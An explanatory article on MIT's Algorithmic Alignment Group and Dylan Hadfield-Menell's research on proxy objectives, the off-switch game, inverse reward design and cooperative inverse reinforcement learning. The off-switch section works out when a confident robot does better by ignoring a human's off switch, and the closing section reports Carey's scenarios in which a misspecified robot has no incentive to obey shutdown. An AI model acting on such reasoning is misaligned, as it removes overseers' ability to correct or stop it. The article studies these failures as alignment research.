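# MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group and its research on AI as a principal-agent problem

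## What is the Algorithmic Alignment Group, and who has worked in it?

The Algorithmic Alignment Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studies how to get AI systems to do what people actually want. It is part of the Embodied Intelligence Group at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who joined the MIT faculty in 2021, leads the group. Its papers range from contracts between learning agents to copyright law and the auditing of language models.

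In AI research, "alignment" means that a system's behaviour matches the goals of the people it serves. Hadfield-Menell approaches it as a principal-agent problem, an idea from economics. Nearly all of the group's writing uses a few terms from economics and machine learning.

### Terms

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal, and whoever carries it out the agent. A shareholder and a manager are a standard example. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), applied these roles to AI. The principal is the person or group on whose behalf a system acts, and the agent is the system. In the mathematics they are written as H, for human, and R, for robot, even when the system isn't a robot.

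The analogy is loose in one respect. A manager may have private interests, such as an easy life, that conflict with the shareholder's, whereas an AI system in Hadfield-Menell's account has no such interests and optimises the goal its designers gave it without trying to cheat. Its instructions don't include the principal's real goal, so it can't detect where the two goals differ.

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the principal. People can rarely write down their utility fully, so designers give the agent a proxy objective, a stated goal that stands in for the true one. One of Hadfield-Menell's examples is an online platform's recommendation system. The company wants the system to find good content, but "good" is hard to define, so engineers have it look for content that users interact with instead. Some of the most engaging content is polarising or addictive. A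 system that optimises engagement well will recommend it, and a more capable system will be better at finding it.

Programming behaviour directly, without specifying a goal, is possible in principle but too hard in practice. Nobody can write out how a mobile robot should respond to everything its sensors might pick up in a cluttered room, and most programs a person might try would do nothing coherent. It is much easier to state a goal and let a general-purpose algorithm search for behaviour that achieves it. Hadfield-Menell compares such algorithms to compilers. They turn a designer's goal into behaviour, as a compiler turns readable code into instructions a machine can run.

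The result of that search is a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation the agent may meet. Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to high reward more likely. Somebody has to choose the reward, so it is a proxy objective too.

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can then answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Predicting text well is different from giving answers people like, so developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which can score any answer, including ones nobody has rated. They then use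 reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that score highly.

In principal-agent terms, the language model is the agent and the reward model is its proxy objective, learned from data where a designer might once have written a formula. It is less clear who the principal is. Shapira, Xiong and Singh point out that standard RLHF typically fits one reward model to people whose disagreements are often substantive, combining their judgements into a single majority compromise.

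### From Berkeley to MIT

Hadfield-Menell took his undergraduate degree at MIT and then went to the University of California, Berkeley, for a PhD. Early on he worked in motion planning, the problem of computing how a robot should move. In a June 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, the host of a podcast on research into existential risk from AI, he said it had been his own job then to make sure that the tests, the simulations and eventually the real robots reflected what he wanted. Nobody needed a theory of this, because a researcher in a laboratory can try again if an experiment goes wrong or hardware breaks.

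Outside the laboratory, the details often have to be right the first time. Hadfield-Menell argued to Filan that AI researchers had become good at optimising goals but still chose those goals by informal judgement, and that this choice now needed study in its own right. He also thought this habit had skewed which systems people build, since a designer who can optimise only what is measurable will end up with shallow measures of value.

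Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan co-chaired Hadfield-Menell's dissertation committee. The other members were Ken Goldberg and Pieter Abbeel, who also advised him. In the acknowledgements, Hadfield-Menell credits Dragan with teaching him experimental rigour and the practical side of human-robot interaction, and Russell with making time for the bigger picture behind a project. He also thanks the staff of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which began operating in 2016. CHAI's interests range from adversarial testing and interpretability to advice for governments, and his own group would later have a similar range.

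He filed the dissertation in the summer of 2021. It argues that incomplete goals put an AI system at odds with its principal, and that a system which treats the goal as uncertain can do better. Funding came from a Berkeley Fellowship, a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, CHAI, OpenAI, and two backers of work on AI risk, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Several US government programmes also contributed, including the research offices of the Navy and the Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA.

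MIT hired him as an assistant professor the same year. In 2022 he became an AI2050 Early Career Fellow, an award from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. According to the Schmidt Sciences profile *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, his fellowship project was to build systems that handle uncertainty about rewards and adapt the "support" of the reward distribution to how much the system can influence the world. The support of a distribution is the set of possibilities to which it gives any probability. For instance, a household robot that cannot open the medicine cabinet needs no hypotheses about how its owner wants the medicines arranged. Once it can open the cabinet, the goals it considers must include some that take the medicines into account. The project continued the work of his dissertation fairly directly.

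MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science (EECS) announced his promotion to associate professor without tenure, effective July 1, 2025, in *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments* (2025). According to the notice, he has taught introductory programming and robotics, a seminar on AI alignment, and a course called "AI: Decision-Making and Society", and he added an ethics module to the robotics teaching. He has also written policy briefs and taken part in international discussions among academics on AI safety. From 2020 to 2024, starting before he finished his PhD, he was CRO, an executive post, at Preamble AI, which offers AI safety as a service.

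### What the group says it is for

Accounts of the group's purpose differ. Hadfield-Menell's fellowship profile from Schmidt Sciences describes his subject as "agent alignment", the search for behaviour that fits the goals of another actor or group of actors. According to the profile, the group looks for algorithmic solutions in three settings: groups of AI systems, principal-agent pairs such as a human and a robot, and society's oversight of machine learning. The profile defines these settings by relationships, without specifying what kind of machine the agent is.

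The Algorithmic Alignment Group's home page describes its work in more practical terms. The group wants better concepts, algorithms and policies, and it emphasises how people and AI systems interact in five areas: value learning (working out what people want from what they do or say), incentives, recommendation, debugging and policy. Debugging, the new item on this list, covers the search for flaws in a trained system, which a researcher can do without any theory of the principal's goals.

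By 2026, Hadfield-Menell listed research on interpreting and evaluating the internals of modern AI systems first on his own page, followed by learning robustly from human feedback and the multi-agent and societal structures needed to oversee such systems. The words "principal" and "agent" no longer appear as a pair, but the work on feedback still involves that relationship, because a person who rates a model's answers is trying to tell an agent what to do.

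The wording alone is weak evidence that the group changed direction sometime between 2022 and 2026, because institutions tend to reuse old biographies. In 2025, MIT EECS used nearly the same language as the fellowship profile, including the principal-agent pairs, and added that Hadfield-Menell aims for frameworks that allow for uncertainty about the objective. Another profile titled *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives his newer rank of associate professor but keeps the older three-way division, with "human-AI teams" in place of the principal-agent pairs.

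The Algorithmic Alignment Group's papers are a better guide to its work than its statements of purpose are. In *Research*, the group lists seven papers for 2022, its first full year, and four concern either the internals of neural networks or ways of making them fail. So this kind of work was already under way when Hadfield-Menell won a fellowship for research on uncertain rewards, although the group's statements of purpose didn't put it first until later.

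### Students and alumni

Stephen Casper co-wrote 20 of the 31 papers that the group lists for 2022 to 2025, far more than any other student. Before MIT he worked at CHAI and in the Kreiman Lab at Harvard. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Stephen Casper*, from his time as a doctoral student, describes his main focus as tools for more interpretable and robust AI, especially ways, mostly automated, to find and fix flaws in how neural networks handle concepts that humans understand. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, later led him to audits of AI systems and the technical side of governance.

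Casper has since finished his PhD and done a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute. He is now an assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to the profile *Stephen Casper (Cas)* from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. He also writes for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks, and was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of priorities for safety research. Sankaranarayanan, a PhD student who works with Hadfield-Menell, also researches interpretability and is interested in how models represent knowledge.

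Co-authorship otherwise doesn't reliably show who belonged to the group, since many co-authors of its papers worked elsewhere. Andreas Haupt is a borderline case. He co-wrote six of the listed papers, several of them on economic questions such as how a recommendation system should treat users who adjust their behaviour to influence it. But his doctorate was in engineering-economic systems, and he names Hadfield-Menell as one of four supervisors, alongside Alessandro Bonatti, Eric Maskin and David Parkes, on his Stanford HAI page, *Andreas Alexander Haupt*. He received the degree in February 2025, according to the Foresight Institute's page *Andreas Haupt*, and is a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, where he works across economics and computer science.

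Haupt's interests overlapped with those of Phillip Christoffersen, who describes himself as a doctoral student in the group. Christoffersen came from the University of Toronto and works on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in a shared environment and each one's best policy depends on what the others do. He, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell wrote together about formal contracts between such agents. Christoffersen also works on neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

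Rui-Jie Yew contributed a good deal to the legal side of the group's early work. According to her CV, she was there from 2021 to 2023, while she did a master's degree in technology and policy with Hadfield-Menell as her advisor. She wrote about how the law might push companies to disclose harms before they happen, and about copyright liability for AI developers. She then moved to a PhD in computer science at Brown University, where she studies data policies for AI and what regulations imply for algorithms.

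Others came to the group's questions through language models. Stewart Slocum is the first author of a paper with Hadfield-Menell on training that preserves variety in a model's answers. Slocum listed a CSAIL address when presenting it in 2025, which shows membership in the laboratory but not necessarily in the group. By October of that year, Slocum was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research program at the AI company, where Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models genuinely believe facts implanted by researchers.

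The *Author Biographies* for Ariba Khan's project with Rashmi Nagpal, Mihir Borkar and Amar Gupta describe her as an incoming master's student who was researching cultural alignment in MIT's "AI Alignment Group", presumably this group under a slightly different name. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell wrote *Randomness, Not Representation*, about how unreliable tests of language models' cultural values are. Hadfield-Menell advised Deepika Raman's MIT thesis, *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models*.

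Rachel Ma's research is probably the closest of any student's to the dissertation. By her own account, she studied computer science and music at Brown and has been a doctoral student in the group since September 2023. She works on assistants that help people with everyday tasks and have to learn each person's preferences through open-ended conversation, without a fixed list of possible goals.

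## Why does an agent with an incomplete objective go wrong?

Hadfield-Menell's dissertation argues that incomplete goals cause misalignment and that uncertainty about the goal can reduce it. It also argues that a family of two-player games, called assistance games, can model the relationship between human and agent. In these games, the two share a goal that only the human knows at the start, and the human may act in ways that teach it to the agent.

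The argument that an agent with an incomplete objective goes wrong is based on two models. In one, a robot takes orders and learns from them, and in the other, an agent optimises a written goal.

### The order-following robot

Someone who picks a drink from their coffee machine's menu every morning while half awake will sometimes pick badly. A machine that always makes what its owner orders will repeat those bad picks, while one that learns the owner's tastes over many mornings can correct them.

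*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this situation. In each round the human, H, orders an action, and the robot, R, sees the order and then chooses which action to take. Every action has features, such as a drink's strength or price, and H's utility is a weighted sum of them. Only H knows the weights. H also makes mistakes, ordering an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value and a larger β makes H more erratic. R estimates the weights from H's orders and takes the action that scores best on that estimate.

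If the robot plans with the average of the weights it considers possible, given the human's orders so far, it can expect to do at least as well as a robot that always obeys. Always obeying is optimal only if the human never errs, because the robot can improve on the human's orders only by sometimes departing from them. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are right.

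All this assumes that R has the right list of features. Suppose the coffee drinker has a weekly calorie budget and orders a lighter drink on days when a big dinner is coming. R can't observe the budget, so it learns to treat the lighter orders as mistakes and serves the high-calorie drink every day.

Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of gap with ten actions and ten relevant features. When R's model lacked some of the features, R disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. In Hadfield-Menell's version of the simulation, R still hadn't recovered after 100 steps, and he describes the mistakes as continuing indefinitely. He doesn't prove this, but the reason is fairly clear. More orders improve R's estimates of the weights on the features in its model, but they can't add a missing feature.

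Irrelevant features do much less harm than missing ones. A robot with irrelevant features in its model learned more slowly and was too obedient for a while, but it had made up the loss by step 100. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

R can sometimes detect that its model is missing a feature. If the model scores drinks by strength alone, no weight on strength makes a medium coffee the single best choice, because either the strongest or the weakest drink always scores at least as well. An order for a medium coffee is therefore a sign that the model is wrong. Milli and colleagues based a check on this idea. R obeyed the first ten orders and counted how often it would have chosen the ordered action itself after learning from that order alone. With a good model this should happen nearly every time, and if it didn't, R kept obeying.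 The check improved results when R lacked features and didn't worsen later results when R had them all.

### Optimising a written goal

Suppose the owner writes a formula for good coffee, and the machine buys beans and equipment to maximise it. The formula has no term for legality or the environment, so the machine buys cheap beans from black-market growers who ruin the land, and spends the savings on better brewing equipment. The coffee improves slightly, but the owner is worse off because they also care about the law and the environment.

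Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this has to happen. In their model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes that the principal values, and utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, rules out high values of all the attributes at once. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The proxy covers only J < L of the attributes and rises with each of those. The agent changes the world gradually, in any way the constraint allows, to maximize the proxy.

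For example, suppose two attributes, x and y, share 100 units of resource, so x + y = 100. True utility is U = ln x + ln y, but the proxy counts only x.

| x (the proxy) | y | U | Change in U per extra unit of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 | +0.04 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 | −0.09 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | −0.99 |

At first the agent does what the principal would want, because x is scarce and y is plentiful. Utility peaks at an even split and returns to its starting value when x reaches 80. Beyond that point the principal would have been better off without the agent, and utility falls without limit as y approaches zero. The proxy rises throughout, so anyone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

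The general theorem concerns the set of states that are feasible (C(s) ≤ 0) and have utility of at least some threshold u (U(s) ≥ u). Suppose this set is compact for every u, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then for any u and any proxy that omits an attribute, fully optimising the proxy brings utility down to u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that the agent can optimise fully while utility keeps returning to at least u.

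The main half of the proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among the feasible states with utility of at least u. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. Lowering an omitted attribute a little frees resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, which gives a new feasible state with a higher proxy score. No feasible state with utility of at least u has a higher proxy score than the old one, so the new state's utility must be below u. An agent that keeps optimising will eventually pass the old state's score, and every state it reaches after that will also have utility below u. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent searches, so a different algorithm wouldn't help.

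Diminishing returns are the natural reason for the set to be compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the example it is 1/x for x and 1/y for y. They prove that the set is compact if three conditions hold:

- each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows, and tends to zero;
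- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute;
- the resource cost of an extra unit of any attribute never drops below some positive minimum.

### How bad is "arbitrarily low"?

The theorem is often summed up as saying that an incomplete goal leads to arbitrarily low utility, which leaves out the condition about floors. For each level of disaster there is some floor low enough to permit it, but with the floors fixed the damage may be small. If y in the example can't fall below 30, the agent finishes at (70, 30) with U at 7.65, and the principal has gained. With a floor of 1 the worst outcome is 4.60. To bring U down to −10, the agent would have to cut y to less than a millionth of a unit. (The logarithm has no value at zero or below, so the example illustrates the theorem's mechanism without strictly meeting its assumptions.)

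Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, the agent ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total utility of 14.1. An even split across all four would give 20, so the loss is serious but limited.

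Hadfield-Menell suggests that, in practice, floors might come from regulation or from changes in how users behave. People may leave a platform before it has destroyed everything they valued about it. The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises completely and that nobody ever changes the proxy. It is good evidence that omissions become harmful with enough optimisation, but designers can't use it to work out how much is too much.

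An objective can also go wrong without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that rewards the real goal but also gives a little reward for something useful only as a means to it. In the main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward M, but the agent then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state, which lowers its average reward. Staying at the means earns a higher average, M/20, so an agent that maximises average reward stays there.

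### Limiting side effects and revising the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied two ways to avoid the loss. For both, they assumed that U is concave and C is convex, which rules out increasing returns.

One remedy is to limit the agent's impact. If the agent must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, and the proxy values the remaining attributes exactly as the principal does, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. But this requires the agent to preserve a long list of attributes that nobody wrote down. The guarantee can also hold without allowing any improvement. At (20, 80) all the resources are in use, so an agent that must keep y at 80 can't raise x.

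Practical proposals therefore penalise change in general. Hadfield-Menell describes one by Armstrong and Levinstein, which compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had never existed. Another, which he wrote with Turner and Tadepalli, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.

The alternative is to revise the proxy as the world changes. At regular intervals, the human looks at the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off. This isn't enough by itself, because an agent might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the human can react. The only safe choice is then to switch the agent off immediately, which gains nothing.

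Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add an assumption that the agent is efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste what it takes from omitted attributes. The human can then build the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivity. Near the current state, any gain in that proxy is a real gain. At (20, 80), the sensitivity of x is 0.05 and that of y is 0.0125, so counting only x is right for now. At (50, 50), the sensitivities are equal, and the human should stop the agent.

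The agent must also change the world slowly enough for the human to keep up, and it must not interfere with the human's ability to revise the goal. The assumption about the human is probably the hardest to meet. To choose the right proxy, the human has to know which attributes matter most at each moment, including those the proxy has ignored. If a platform's operators left out community well-being because it was hard to measure, they may not notice when it becomes scarce. Still, this is less demanding than writing down everything they value in advance.

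Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. If the human keeps choosing a proxy that contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds everything else fixed, resources move from where they matter least to where they matter most. The world then converges on the best state the human could have. Hadfield-Menell's practical versions of both remedies use inverse reward design, which treats a written goal as evidence about the true one.

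### How far does the comparison with economics hold?

Economists had already found similar problems with human agents. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for work a principal can measure may draw effort away from work she can't. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will teach to the test and neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Hadfield-Menell applies the lesson to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward speed but not defensive driving, so she may need to reward speed less than would otherwise make sense. He regards incomplete proxies as an extreme case of this problem, in which the principal measures some tasks perfectly and others not at all.

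Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, compared reward functions to contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). A complete contract would set out the parties' obligations in every possible situation, and would align principal and agent perfectly. Real contracts have gaps because people fail to foresee some situations, careful drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) observes in its account of the argument that contracts that try to cover everything tend to be complex and strange. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, and revising a proxy works in a similar way.

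Human agents, however, have help filling the gaps in their contracts. An employee sent to get coffee knows not to make a mess on the way, though no contract mentions it, and courts supply terms that the parties never wrote. Hadfield-Menell argues that AI systems need a similar way to draw on outside norms. Language models now learn many norms from text, which narrows the difference, but a system's objective can still give no weight to a norm it has learned.

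The textbook agent has private interests and often has information that the principal lacks. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which makes the same link to economics, describes a principal designing incentives for an agent whose actions she can observe only imperfectly. In the order-following model, the private information is the goal, which only the human knows. Because an artificial agent's preferences are, in Hadfield-Menell's words, "much more of a blank slate", some of the economists' explanations for gaps, such as a party staying silent to protect a secret, don't carry over. Those explanations become relevant again when a designer and a user with different aims share one system.

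These differences limit what economics can predict about AI. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that research on delegation is evidence against some of the more alarming forecasts, because those forecasts seem to imply enormous agency rents, the gains an agent makes at its principal's expense. But most models of delegation assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they exclude the accidents that worry AI researchers, which involve an action nobody anticipated. Very few models have a principal who is less capable than the agent, and most assume that someone can enforce the contract. Their conclusions also depend heavily on the details of each model. Agency rents also don't include any harm an agent does later with the wealth or influence it has gained.

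Economists could extend the models, and a few have studied principals who are unaware of some of the agent's actions. The objection to this work is that its results follow almost directly from its assumptions, since a model that includes a harmful action the principal has overlooked will show the principal getting hurt. The objection isn't decisive, because supply and demand is also a simple model with unsurprising conclusions, and it is very useful. The doubts also don't affect Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because its conclusion doesn't come from economics and it involves no wages, courts or hidden effort.

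LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, accepts the principal-agent framework but concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance. On this account, a system can fail because its stated goal is wrong, because people can't see or check what it does, or because the people it affects want different things. Fixing one of these doesn't fix the others. Predictive policing, for example, aims to reduce crime, but the data record arrests, which partly reflect where the police already patrol. The system sends more officers to those areas, they make more arrests, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. The residents have the least power to correct it. LaCroix argues that a system can only be aligned enough for particular people and with particular trade-offs, and that institutions have to keep negotiating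 both.

The best reply is that the overoptimisation theorem assumes a single principal with settled values, and the loss still occurs. A society that agreed completely about what it wanted would still have to specify that for a machine. LaCroix partly accepts this, describing the account as a complement to technical work. He also grants that narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, are comparatively easy to align because their targets are precise and few people have a direct stake in them. But revising the proxy requires someone with the authority to decide that it has gone wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give that job to "the human", and their model has no way to settle a disagreement between a platform's users and its owners about when to revise the proxy.

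## Can an agent that is unsure of its goal do better?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies work only if a human can stop the agent or change its goal. An agent certain of its goal has a reason to prevent both, because it can't achieve that goal if it is switched off or given a different one. As an alternative, Hadfield-Menell proposes an agent that serves a human while unsure what she wants, and treats her behaviour as evidence of it.

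### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot, R, that is considering an action worth U to a human, H. H knows U, but R has only a probability distribution over it. R can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or announce the action and wait for H to either allow it or switch R off.

If H never makes a mistake, she allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over R's beliefs, and acting is worth E[U]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0. R therefore never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

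Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. Waiting for H has an expected value of 8 if she never errs, because she blocks the action when it is harmful. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, the expected value of waiting is 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e, which exceeds 4 only if e is below one third. If H errs more often than that, R does better, by its own estimate, if it ignores the switch.

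Sometimes that is the right decision. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But R makes this judgement itself, and it tolerates less human error as it grows more confident. If the probability that the action is good rises to 0.99, acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10.1e, so R waits only if H errs less than about 2% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell gives a formula for the case where R's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over R's next-best option is

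σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that H allows an action worth U, so the slope π′ measures how strongly her decision depends on the action's value. C is the event that she overrules what R would have done alone. R has more reason to wait when it is unsure of U and H's decision depends strongly on U. If her decision did not depend on U, the slope would be zero and waiting could never be the better option.

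More uncertainty isn't always better. A very unsure robot has a strong incentive to wait for H, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that it becomes too inefficient to be useful to her.

### Reading a written goal in its context

The off-switch model takes R's uncertainty as given, whereas inverse reward design derives it from the goal that a designer writes down. Designers usually test this goal, which is a proxy for what they want, in some development environment and keep it if the resulting behaviour looks good. The proxy is therefore good evidence about what they want in that environment, but poor evidence about anything the environment didn't contain.

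Hadfield-Menell turns this into a calculation:

1. The designer writes proxy weights w̃ on features of the world, such as types of terrain, with a development environment Ẽ in mind.
2. For each candidate set of true weights w, R works out how much true utility an agent optimising w̃ would produce in Ẽ. Call this V(w̃; w).
3. R assumes that designers usually choose good proxies, so P(w̃ | w, Ẽ) is proportional to exp(V(w̃; w)/β). As before, a larger β means a more error-prone human.
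4. Bayes' rule gives P(w | w̃, Ẽ), which is proportional to P(w̃ | w, Ẽ)·P(w).
5. In a new environment, R draws sample weights from this distribution and picks the plan that does best under the worst of them.

Step 3 takes a lot of computation. To get a true probability, R has to compare the proxy with every other proxy the designer could have written, and each comparison requires solving another planning problem. Hadfield-Menell approximates the full comparison with a sample of alternative proxies.

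He tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The development maps contained a target, dirt and grass but no lava, while lava covered 5% of each test map. A robot that took the proxy literally went straight through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design went round it. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour on the development maps, so the robot couldn't rule out that lava was very bad.

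R also avoided lava when it had no lava indicator, only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. It did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that sorted every square into one of the three familiar types, which could label lava as a target. A robot that plans for the worst will also avoid unfamiliar things that its owner would have liked.

The same calculation can combine several proxies. If a designer writes one for each of several environments, R multiplies their likelihoods to get a single distribution over the true goal. To test whether this makes the designer's job easier, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors recruited 30 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person used sliders to set reward weights for five grid maps with five types of terrain, once with separate weights for each map and once with a single set for all five. The maps showed the route that a hidden true reward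 would produce, and participants tried to reproduce it. The researchers then measured regret, the shortfall in true reward, on 100 new maps.

Writing separate objectives led to lower regret (p < 0.01) and took less time (p = 0.04) than writing a single one. Participants rated the separate method 5.49 for ease of use on a seven-point scale, against 2.35 for the single objective. Everyone wrote the separate objectives first, so practice should have favoured the single one. A second study, in which 60 people set weights for a robot arm moving around a person, a vase and a table, gave similar results.

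The advantage depended on the task. The two methods took about the same time with three, seven or nine maps, and performed similarly when each map contained only two of the terrain types or all five. Participants could also see the desired route, which real designers usually can't. So the study is good evidence that people find a known goal easier to express in pieces, but it didn't test whether they would notice that they had left something out of the goal.

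### Why the human should teach

In these models, H's behaviour is a fixed source of evidence. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) lets her choose it strategically. Hadfield-Menell defines a CIRL game by the following parts:

- S, the states of the world, and P_S, the distribution of the starting state;
- A_H and A_R, the actions available to H and R;
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state;
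- Θ, the possible goals, and P_θ, the distribution from which H's goal θ comes;
- U(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the utility that both players receive;
- γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that discounts later utility.

Both players see the state and each other's actions, but only H sees θ. Both aim to maximise the expected discounted sum of U.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function by watching what she does. Hadfield-Menell used a morning routine to explain to Filan how CIRL differs. A robot that inferred a person's rewards and naively adopted them might wash its own face and try to drink coffee, whereas a CIRL robot would have her coffee ready. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that she behaves as if nobody were watching. In CIRL, she benefits from what the robot does later, so she can gain overall by giving up some immediate reward to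 teach it.

For example, suppose H and R make office supplies. A paperclip is worth w to H and a staple is worth 1 − w. H goes first and can make two items. R, which doesn't know w at the start, can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If w is 0.49, H's best action in isolation is to make two staples, worth 1.02. But R will then conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, her items are worth 0.02 less, but R makes 50 of each and the total is 51, about 4 more.

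Hadfield-Menell calls a pair of strategies a pedagogic equilibrium when each is the best response to the other. He also simulated teaching on a larger scale, with 500 random reward functions in a grid world. The simulated human gave a demonstration, and R then acted on what it had learned. An expert who simply maximised reward went to the best spot and stayed there, so R learned little about anywhere else. A teacher also visited the other good areas. Teaching cut R's regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with three reward features and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. However, the simulated teacher knew how R learned, which a real person might not.

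Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about the other's beliefs. CIRL is easier because the players share a goal and R has no private information. It can be treated as a problem for a coordinator who doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives R an action and gives H a rule listing what to do for each possible θ. H follows the rule for the real θ, and everyone updates the same belief about it. The coordinator's problem is a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that can't see part of the state. The pair doesn't need to remember any history beyond what is captured in the state of the world and R's belief about θ.

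The coordinator still has too many rules to choose from at each step. With three actions and ten possible goals, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049. But H knows θ, so an algorithm can work out her best action for each goal separately. With this shortcut, solving a CIRL game takes roughly as long as solving a POMDP of similar size.

### When the human is still learning

Sometimes people don't know in advance what they will like. Hadfield-Menell models this with a multi-armed bandit, a set of slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. On each turn, the human (H) suggests an arm and the robot (R) decides which one to pull. Only H sees whether it pays out.

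Suppose H follows a rule called "win-stay, lose-shift", suggesting the same arm again if it paid and a different one if it didn't. If arm A pays 90% of the time and arm B pays 50%, H playing alone would keep leaving A after its occasional losses and win about 83% of her pulls, compared with 90% if she always chose A. But R can tell from each of her suggestions whether the last pull paid, so it can learn as if it saw the payouts itself and settle on A.

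This works only if R decodes her suggestions correctly. If R took a repeated suggestion to mean a loss and a change to mean a win, A would seem to pay only 10% of the time, and R would settle on B. Hadfield-Menell found that R can learn optimally from such a code, but can also do arbitrarily badly if it misreads the code. A strategy that depends on teaching is therefore riskier with an unfamiliar user.

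### What if the agent's assumptions are wrong?

The main objection to assistance games is that R defers for the right reasons only if its model of H and her possible goals is correct. The bandit failure is an example, and the order-following robot with a missing feature had the same problem.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents four scenarios in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes R's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers had proposed four conditions for corrigibility, roughly an agent's willingness to let people correct it. According to MIRI's *New paper*, Carey's scenarios violate those conditions.

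This can happen in the earlier example if the programmer leaves out the −20 outcome. R is then certain that the action is worth +10, so R gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error makes acting better than waiting. If H presses the switch, R can only conclude that she has made a mistake. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module, so that safety doesn't depend on the whole prior being right.

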